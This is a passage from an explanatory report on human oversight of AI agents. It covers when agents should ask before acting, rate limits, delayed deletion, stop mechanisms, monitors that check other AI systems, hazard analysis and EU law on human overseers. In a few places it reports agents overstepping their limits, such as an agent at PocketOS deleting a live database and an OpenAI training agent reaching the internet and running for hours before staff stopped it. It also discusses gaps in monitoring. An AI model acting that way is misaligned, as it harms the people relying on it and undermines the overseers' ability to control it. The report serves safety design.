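Suppose an agent is about to merge two customer records that look like duplicates. A wrong merge takes two hours to repair. The agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the decision is wrong 2% of the time if it asks. Asking therefore saves 8% of 120 minutes, or 9.6 minutes on average. If the interruption costs five minutes and the delay costs the equivalent of one, the agent should ask. Small changes can reverse the answer:

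| Situation | Average loss avoided | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.6 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask |
| Agent is wrong only 5% of the time | 3.6 minutes | 6 minutes | Act |
| Agent is wrong 10% of the time, but repairs take 10 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 6 minutes | Act |
| Agent is wrong 5% of the time, and repairs take 40 hours | 72 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask |
| Agent is wrong 10% of the time, but the person catches only 14% of its mistakes | 1.7 minutes | 6 minutes | Act |

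The last row uses roughly the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Each needless question may make people less attentive to the next, so an agent that asks too often makes all its questions less useful.

The calculation is only as reliable as the agent's estimates. If the agent estimates that it is wrong 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%, it will calculate no benefit from asking. If its information doesn't show that a storage volume holds live data, it will estimate the harm from deleting the volume as close to zero.

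### A meeting postponed almost 50 times

The calculation also needs a realistic estimate of when the person will answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe their agent Friday, which could reschedule meetings and tell other agents if its user would be late. Members of a research group at the University of Southern California each had one. The first version learned from users' choices when to decide and when to ask, but if it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room.

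The developers then made Friday act alone after five minutes without a reply. One Friday reached this limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another generalized too broadly from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had correctly learned didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

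Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again and finally decide by itself. The value of such a strategy is

average over possible reply times of (quality of the decision − cost of waiting − cost of any postponement).

Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. From such estimates, the researchers calculated the value of several strategies:

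| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The units are arbitrary, and the enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for keeping people waiting grows exponentially. The comparison within each row is more informative. Asking helps a lot when the user is in the office, but adds nothing when a large meeting is waiting for someone who probably won't reply in time. Postponing that meeting also does more harm than good. Postponing to allow more time for a reply generally helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

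The agent should stop waiting when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of getting the person's answer instead of its own. If each minute of delay does the same harm and a reply stays equally likely from one minute to the next, an agent that was right to start waiting never has a reason to stop. For example, when replies take five minutes on average, it can always expect to wait another five, however long it has already waited. A time-out makes sense if each minute does more harm than the last, or if silence suggests that the person has gone away.

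Ten people used the improved system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters happened again. This result is encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. The model also assumed that a user who replied was always right.

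Some people also started coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users could set firm limits, and some banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime.

### Planning together and sharing control

Agents built on language models can discuss a plan before they start, which the first Fridays couldn't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes this *co-planning* in the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later used to study checking. The agent lists its intended steps in ordinary language, and the user edits or accepts them. If the agent plans to search Amazon for a laptop charger, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the right one can correct the plan before the agent wastes time there. Once work begins, the agent's instructions are to ask for help only if the task needs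 clarifying or its own attempts have failed.

The researchers tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. On its own, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. They also tested it with a language model playing the user. When this simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question, the agent answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no such plan, the agent answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in 4.3%.

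Besides answering questions, the simulated user gave feedback on plans and, in the first case, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The experiment therefore shows that knowledgeable help is valuable, but not how much of these gains came from a few well-timed questions. A simulated user also replies promptly and never gets tired of being asked.

The people who worked on the aquarium question with this agent often edited its plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get the questions all at once. Half thought the agent didn't need permission to put something in a shopping cart, though others wanted it to ask before paying. The agent didn't always follow changes to the plan, so editing gave people less control than it appeared to.

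Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, tested a different way to share control. Their web agent shows its next step for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can take over at any point and hand control back later. Here are the results for 27 tasks:

| Who did the work | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GPT-4o) | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
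| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Person and agent (GPT-4o) | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person and agent (Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model) | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The person and the GPT-4o agent did better together than either did alone, but they beat the person working alone by less than two tasks in 27. With the smaller model, the pair did worse than a person working alone. Three of the researchers acted as the users, and they presumably knew better than most people how the agent tends to fail.

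Counting steps also understates the person's effort. The agent carries out a mistaken suggestion after five seconds unless the user stops it, so the user has to watch every suggestion. Sharing control this way saves a lot of clicking but much less attention.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and fail less often on tasks like these, so a person can probably add less.

### Predicting when people will step in

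An agent could save more of its user's attention if it knew when they would want to intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with CowPilot. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past parts of websites that the agent couldn't handle. They fell into four groups. One group intervened late and finished the job themselves, another passed control back and forth with the agent, a third made quick corrections early on, and the fourth hardly intervened.

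The researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The accuracy of one of them, Gemma 27B, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. However, a model that never predicted an intervention would also score 85.3%, because people stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps. The published scores imply these counts:

| Model | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 other steps |
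|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |

Training mostly made Gemma raise fewer alarms. This is still useful, because after training, half of its alarms came when the user did step in, compared with about a fifth for the two commercial models. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

Guo and colleagues then built an agent that asks only when it predicts that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier users had rated CowPilot. Twelve of the sixteen had never used CowPilot, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gain. The comparison also used ratings rather than the number of tasks people completed correctly.

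A bigger problem is that the models learn when people do intervene, not when people should. If users overlook a mistake, the model learns that it doesn't need to ask at that point. The researchers left the hands-off group out of the training because it provided no interventions to learn from, even though people who rarely watch an agent depend most on it to ask at the right time.

### Unclear authority and unfinished actions

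Better predictions wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. Even an agent that could predict with 99% accuracy which job offer its user would accept shouldn't accept it for them. In a report for multi-agent systems researchers, Mirsky and colleagues note that people usually tell an agent what result they want much more clearly than which decisions it may make. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. The expected-loss formula can't fully account for these permissions.

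An agent's authority also affects how it should interpret silence. Friday could reasonably postpone a meeting if nobody replied, because the group had agreed to let it. Without that agreement, an agent shouldn't treat an unanswered request as permission. The user and the agent need to settle beforehand whether, if nobody replies, the agent should wait, take a reversible step or ask someone else.

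Handing over is harder when the agent has already started. Suppose an assistant has told three of five people about a new meeting time when its user decides to keep the old one. If the assistant simply stops, those three will come at the wrong time. Besides a way to stop it, the user needs to know whom it has told, what it has promised and which messages are still waiting to go out.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend recording responsibilities and commitments alongside the task's progress, so that after a failure the parties coordinate again and the system doesn't just call the model again. They want users to be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action. They also argue that developers of language-model agents have neglected older research on these problems. This criticism seems fair, since the Fridays' time-out failures would be easy to repeat today.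 But the older methods need estimates of reply times, costs and error rates, and Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that the methods' guarantees may fail if an agent misreads a request or a tool has unexpected effects.

### Teammate or tool?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to treating machines as teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his writing, he asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports his related argument that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of using computers' particular strengths, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors.

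Shneiderman's alternative is a powerful tool. HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his university laboratory, calls such systems "supertools" and says they can combine high automation with high human control. The ten-level scale doesn't allow for this, because the person's control falls as the machine's rises. Sarkar (2023) adds the moral objection that talk of "collaboration" with AI hides the work of the people behind it and takes away their credit.

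One reply is that a teammate doesn't have to think like a person. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a human-factors discussion group, mentions search-and-rescue teams that include dogs. That example supports the reply, but it is less reassuring about AI agents, because a handler can get to know a dog over years, while an update can change an agent overnight. Bruni and colleagues, who build systems for people and machines to use together, call the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick".

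The experiments give only indirect evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but many of those people were receiving advice, not passing control back and forth. The CowPilot results are more favourable but come from far fewer people. Neither set of results shows whether the same agent would work better if its users thought of it as a tool rather than a teammate. To find out, researchers would have to change only how the agent is described and measure how often people caught its mistakes.

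In practice, the two sides want many of the same things. Klein and colleagues also asked for predictable, controllable machines, and they doubted that any automation that existed or was expected at the time could fully take on a human teammate's commitments. The choice of word matters more for another of their challenges, making agents able to negotiate about goals. An agent can usefully point out that two of its user's requests conflict, but that doesn't mean it should have a say in which one to drop.

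## Designs that buy time and limit damage

Whether people think of an agent as a tool or a teammate, it will sometimes make a mistake without asking anyone first. The damage then depends on how fast the harm develops, how far it can spread, and how fast a person or another machine responds. Roughly,

damage = speed of harm × time until something stops it, up to the total the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent starts overwriting customer records with wrong data at 50 a second, and someone stops it after ten minutes. By then it has damaged 30,000 records. If the agent were limited to one record a second, it would have damaged only 600 in that time. If it had access to only 2,000 records, it couldn't damage more than those, however long it ran. If software stopped it after 20 seconds, it would damage 1,000. None of these designs makes the agent less likely to go wrong, but they limit the damage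 even from mistakes that nobody has thought of.

### Rate limits

A *rate limit* caps how much can happen in a given period. During AWS's October 2025 outage, unreliable health checks led load balancers to remove healthy machines. AWS said afterward that it was adding a rate limit, called "velocity control", on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks make it stop using a location. With a limit of 10%, for example, bad checks could remove only three of 30 machines, and the other 27 would keep serving customers while someone investigated.

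The drawback is that when 27 machines really have failed, the limit makes the load balancer keep sending customers to them. A designer has to judge whether a sudden wave of reported failures is more likely to come from broken machines or broken checks. The limit also applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them could still remove their permitted share of machines at once.

Rate limits can also slow a recovery. AWS's engineers restricted incoming work to clear the backlogs, so customers trying to start virtual machines kept getting a "request limit exceeded" error even after the machines could start again. The engineers began relaxing the restrictions at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m. AWS now plans to tie some limits to the length of the queue, so that they tighten when a backlog grows.

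It is safer to limit what an agent's commands affect, such as the number of records deleted or dollars spent per hour, than to limit the number of commands. One command can do all the damage, as happened at PocketOS. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single shell command or API call can replace many clicks, which makes an agent more efficient but each mistake more serious.

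### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new system to a few users first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong, so an early fault reaches fewer people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages for the company's most advanced models. Models stay in isolated test environments during research. Staff then use them under close monitoring, and outside users get access last.

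A small first stage easily misses rare faults. If an agent does something destructive in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial that lasts a week will also miss a fault that takes a month to appear, such as a backup program that slowly fills its disk.

In a staged release, the old and new versions also have to run side by side for a while. Knight Capital did this by accident, and the mixture of versions made the new code dangerous. A company therefore needs to test the mixture as well as the new version.

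### Delayed and reversible actions

A delay before deletion gives people longer to undo an agent's mistakes without slowing the agent. Railway, for example, now delays every deletion of a storage volume by 48 hours.

The delay helps only if somebody learns of the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, the data will have been gone since Sunday evening. An alert to someone on call would fix this, as would a delay of more than 63 hours. Permanent deletion should also require a credential that the agent doesn't have, so that the agent can't cut the delay short.

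Many harmful actions cannot be undone. Chen and colleagues list a deleted file, a leaked secret and an unintended transfer, and a backup helps only with the first. For the others, the delay has to come before the action takes effect. For instance, an e-mail system could hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, though this would inconvenience anyone waiting for a reply.

### Narrow permissions

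Permissions limit how far harm can spread, but an agent can do harm by combining permissions that look safe separately. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose job requires permission to read events, change them and send e-mails. When its user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and e-mails the other person to explain why, revealing what the appointment is for.

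Doshi and colleagues propose rules that treat each flow of information between tools in one of four ways. The system blocks some flows, such as private details going into an e-mail to someone who shouldn't see them. It requires others, such as a notice to every participant after a meeting moves. It allows safe flows without asking, and asks the user about unclear ones. A program outside the agent enforces the rules before each tool runs, so they hold even if the agent misunderstands them.

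The researchers tested a mathematical model of the calendar agent by having software search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The search quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. But the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real agents. The rules also depend on labels that mark data as private and tools as able to send it outside, so the system will let the medical appointment through if somebody labels it "public".

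### Isolation

Isolation also limits harm by keeping a fault in one part of a system from affecting the others. AWS divides its service into regions meant to work separately. During the October outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to pass between them and the tables in Northern Virginia.

Isolation fails when the separate parts of a system share a dependency that nobody remembers. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region. A defect had made Redshift look up users through a system in Northern Virginia, wherever the customer was. Customers who logged in with locally stored accounts had no trouble.

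Dependencies like this are hard to spot while everything works. An organisation can look for them by cutting a connection at a time it chooses and seeing what stops. It could run the same test on agents that are supposed to work separately, since they may share a login, a model provider or a folder.

### Stopping within 35 seconds

A stop mechanism shortens response time. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a description of the system that tracks the company's research jobs, gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request to run the model. Most of the process is immediate, but the system caches permissions for a short time, which causes a delay that OpenAI is trying to remove.

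The value of a 35-second stop depends on how long the harm takes:

| Case | Duration | Effect of a 35-second stop if someone had given the order at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in a share price | Under 1.5 seconds | None |
| Deletion at PocketOS | 9 seconds | None |
| Knight Capital's faulty trading | About 45 minutes | A loss of about $6 million instead of over $460 million, at the average rate |
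| AWS outage | 14.5 hours | Little, because most of the harm came from services that had already stopped |

The third column is optimistic because it assumes that someone gives the order at once, which nobody does. For example, in September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI reached the internet, which it wasn't supposed to do. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

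Even if someone had used a 35-second stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have had more than 15 minutes to act. Making the stop instant would cut that time by 35 seconds, while halving the time to the alert would cut it by six minutes. A faster stop matters more when software decides to stop the agent, and OpenAI's monitoring can pause some jobs without waiting for a person. Even then, a 35-second stop would take almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion did.

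Stopping a model's output doesn't stop the actions it has already started. If an agent has told a database to delete a million records, the database may keep deleting them after the agent has stopped. Engineers therefore also need a way to cancel unfinished commands and withdraw the agent's credentials.

Control Room also blocks model output if Control Room itself breaks down or someone tampers with it, which engineers call *failing closed*. This suits research, where a false stop wastes computing time, but an agent that manages hospital beds would need a different design, because patients keep arriving when the agent stops.

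### Pauses in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses on a much larger scale. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later adopted price bands that block trades too far from recent prices, and lowered the thresholds for market-wide pauses, called *circuit breakers*. Trading pauses when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

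China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it ended for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The German broadcaster DW reports that the index reached 7% one minute after trading resumed from the first pause. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day.

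A trading pause can speed up selling because investors see it coming. The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* explains that when the whole market is about to close, anyone who might need to sell has a reason to do it now, and their selling brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so an investor who came back from the first pause could expect the second almost immediately. In the US, once the market has fallen 7%, its total loss has to nearly double before the next pause.

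The timing fits this explanation, but prices were already falling before each pause and might have kept falling without one. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

Research on other markets is divided. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market in which prices swing more wildly as the market approaches the threshold for a pause, which makes a pause more likely. Their data supported the model's predictions. In the model, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall. After US trading stopped four times in March 2020, Chen asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether such frequent pauses were necessary when the market was reacting to a real shock.

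In contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine circuit-breaker events in six countries in March 2020 and found less trading and more stability in the run-up to most of them.

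These findings can be compatible. An investor has little reason to rush if they expect to wait a few minutes, but a strong reason if they may be unable to sell until the next day. If that is the explanation, a pause is safest when it is short and participants don't fear losing their last chance to act. The same might apply to agents. If a company announces that no agent may change live systems after 5 p.m., people may set all their agents to work at 4:30, when the reviewers are busiest.

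A pause also has to give someone time to do something useful. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return to the E-mini market, but in China, investors were just as afraid after a 15-minute pause and closer to the point at which trading would stop for the day.

### Finding the hazards first

Before choosing among these devices, designers need to know what they are protecting against. Nancy Leveson, a critic of Perrow's pessimism, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for this purpose. It treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The sensor and the computer both work as designed, but the computer mistakes the vibration for touchdown and switches off the thrusters,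 and the craft crashes.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Here is how it might work for a coding agent with access to a company's live database.

**The designers define the losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything the people involved find unacceptable. This company doesn't want to lose its customers' data, expose it, or leave customers unable to use the service. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst case. Examples are live records with no usable copy, private records that outsiders can read, and a database that doesn't respond to customers' requests. The designers restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "live records must always have a usable copy". They leave open how to meet the constraint so that they don't settle on a solution too early.

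**Drawing the control loops** can be enough to show that someone lacks either control or feedback. The agent controls the database by sending commands, and learns about its state from the replies. The developer controls the agent through instructions and a stop button, and learns what the agent is doing from its log. Each acts on a *process model*, meaning their beliefs about what they control. The drawing might show that a manager receives the agent's alerts but can't withdraw its credentials, or that an engineer has a stop button but can't see the log.

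**Look for unsafe actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to changes in the structure of the live database:

| What goes wrong | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't make a needed change | It releases code that uses a new column but never adds the column, so the service fails | The release system must refuse code that needs a missing column |
| The agent makes a harmful change | It deletes a live table, believing that it is working on the test copy | The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete live tables |
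| The agent acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It removes an old column while other programs still read it | The agent may remove a column only after every program has stopped using it |
| The change ends too soon or lasts too long | It locks a table for an hour, and customers can't place orders | The database must cancel any change that locks a table for more than a few seconds |

**The analysis covers why each unsafe action might happen.** The agent could delete a live table because the two databases have similar names and their replies look the same, so every reply should state which database it comes from. The analysis also covers safe commands that don't take effect. The developer might press stop while the database is still working through a deletion, so the stop button has to cancel the deletion too.

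The developer's actions need the same analysis as the agent's. One unsafe action is the developer failing to press stop during a deletion. A likely reason is that the log reports the deletion only when it is complete, in which case more training or attentiveness would not help.

The handbook describes the four kinds of unsafe action as provably complete, but an analysis can still be incomplete because people have to think of the situations themselves. The founder of PocketOS, who didn't know what his token could do, might have left deletion out of the drawing. STPA considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is. A team can rank its findings by the size of the loss, but needs other methods to decide whether an unlikely danger justifies an expensive fix.

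Coding agents pose an additional problem because an agent that can write its own commands has an unlimited number of possible actions, whereas an aircraft's brake controller has only a handful. Doshi and colleagues used a version of STPA to derive the rules for their calendar agent. They concentrate on agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general agent.

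The most useful result may be that the company doesn't need a safeguard. Kroll and colleagues argue that removing a hazard from the design is better than controlling it, and that AI research pays too little attention to this. If the coding agent works on a copy of the database with invented customer records, it can't delete or expose real ones. Someone still has to apply the agent's changes to the live database, but that is a smaller and slower job to supervise.

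### AI systems that check other AI systems

Some harmful actions can't be ruled out in advance and happen too fast for a person to catch. Another AI system can check each action in seconds or less, at any hour. Unlike the people in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier didn't get worse during a session.

A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if half of each checker's misses are cases that both misunderstand in the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar data, the pair misses about 5.3%, and adding more similar checkers can't reduce that below 5%. The agent may share the misunderstanding too. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy because of a misleading file name, a checker that reads the same file name may well make the same mistake.

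Checkers are more likely to make different mistakes if they have different information. For example, one checker could use the hosting company's records to find out whether a database is live, instead of relying on what the agent reports. Using models from different developers should help too, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

Extra checks can create new dangers. Sagan, who studied the safety of nuclear weapons, warned that redundancy makes a system more complex and can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent, as AWS's extra Enactors did. He also warned that people may do less because they expect a backup to catch the problem, and that organisations may take greater risks because they feel protected. For example, a company might give an agent access to live data because a classifier is watching it. The *STPA Handbook* similarly warns that when several controllers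 are in charge of the same process, each may assume that another will act.

A checker therefore needs a hazard analysis too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a report e-mailed with unresolved errors. A more capable model wouldn't remove either of these hazards.

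OpenAI says that checking one action at a time is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, because their purpose may be visible only in the whole sequence of actions. An agent that deletes one old file every few minutes may appear to be doing routine cleanup at each step and still empty an archive by the evening. But a checker that waits to see the pattern will discover it only after some of the files are gone.

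In October 2026 METR, an outside evaluation group, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. A company that relies on such a monitor should therefore decide how much damage it could accept if the monitor failed, and set the agent's permissions accordingly. For example, a credential that can't delete live data still prevents deletion when the agent and the monitor are both mistaken.

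## What the law asks of human overseers, and who answers for failures

Most of these designs are optional, but the law requires that people be able to oversee certain systems. The company that builds such a system, the *provider*, designs the screens and controls for oversight. The organisation that uses it, the *deployer*, names a person to oversee it, and everyone then expects that person to catch failures.

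Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort job applications, and it rejects 3,700 people overnight. The recruiter who oversees the agent would need over 120 hours to review each rejection for two minutes.

The EU AI Act's detailed rules for such cases apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing loans, as well as safety components in transport and surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

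### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain despite the Act's other safeguards. It must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

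The system must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

| What overseers must be able to do | What this means for the recruiter | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that rejections have doubled since last week | Totals don't reveal most individual mistakes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranked list is persuasive | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors |
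| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means | An explanation from the agent may repeat its mistake |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reinstate a rejected applicant | Someone else may already have the job |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the sorting | The night's rejections have already gone out |

Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have. A stop button that takes 35 seconds might seem to satisfy its requirement that overseers be able to stop the system, even if the agent can do serious harm in nine seconds. A court could still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee such an agent.

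The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The final version of Article 14 still mostly describes what the system must allow overseers to do. Article 26 contains the rules for choosing and supporting them.

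### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the other duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer in the example would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It would have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it had reason to think the agent posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay".

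This describes a real job better than Article 14 does, because a recruiter without the authority to suspend the agent can't do the job. But Article 26 doesn't set a maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their staff. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch.

The Act places these duties on organisations, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The Act doesn't make the recruiter personally liable for missing an error, but the recruiter could still be dismissed, or prosecuted under other laws.

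### When the rules apply, and to which agents

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

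The Omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers remains. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

A system already on the market when the rules start can be exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and so can later copies of the same system. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. AI agents may lose this exemption sooner than other products because developers often replace the underlying models, but that depends on whether replacing a model counts as a significant design change.

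There is little official EU guidance on how to oversee AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on the requirements is to follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14.

The draft still matters for general-purpose agents. Under its interpretation, which isn't binding, a provider that promotes an agent for high-risk work can't avoid the rules by excluding that work in its terms of service. An employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a CV sorter may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. PocketOS's agent would probably have fallen outside the rules, since maintaining software for car-rental companies isn't a listed high-risk use.

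### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The US Defense Department has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023, as far as public records show. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. US officials told United Nations talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and when to switch on a missile-defence system, which then fires by itself.

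The directive makes up for some of this vagueness with engineering requirements. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and operators need controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching the system on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships are exempt, although they leave operators very little time to intervene.

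The directive is more realistic about speed than Article 14, since it allows people to exercise their judgement before the machine acts. But it is an internal policy, and the department decides for itself what is appropriate.

### Tracking and tracing

Many critics of autonomous weapons ask for *meaningful human control* instead. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, and note that the United States considers it subjective and ambiguous. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

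- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at the critical moment, so in principle people can have meaningful control over an agent that acts in seconds. Suppose a company lets an agent delete test files but gives it no way to delete customer records. The limit reflects the company's reasons, and the engineer who set it knows what the agent can reach. Both remain true if the engineer is asleep when the agent runs.

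The PocketOS case fails both tests. The agent's behaviour didn't reflect the founder's obvious reasons for keeping the customer database, and apparently nobody knew both that the token could delete the database and that the agent could reach the token.

The theory is useful because it shifts attention from the person watching the agent to the people who set its limits. It is less useful as a legal test because it doesn't specify how closely a system must track people's reasons or how much the responsible person must understand.

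### The death of Elaine Herzberg

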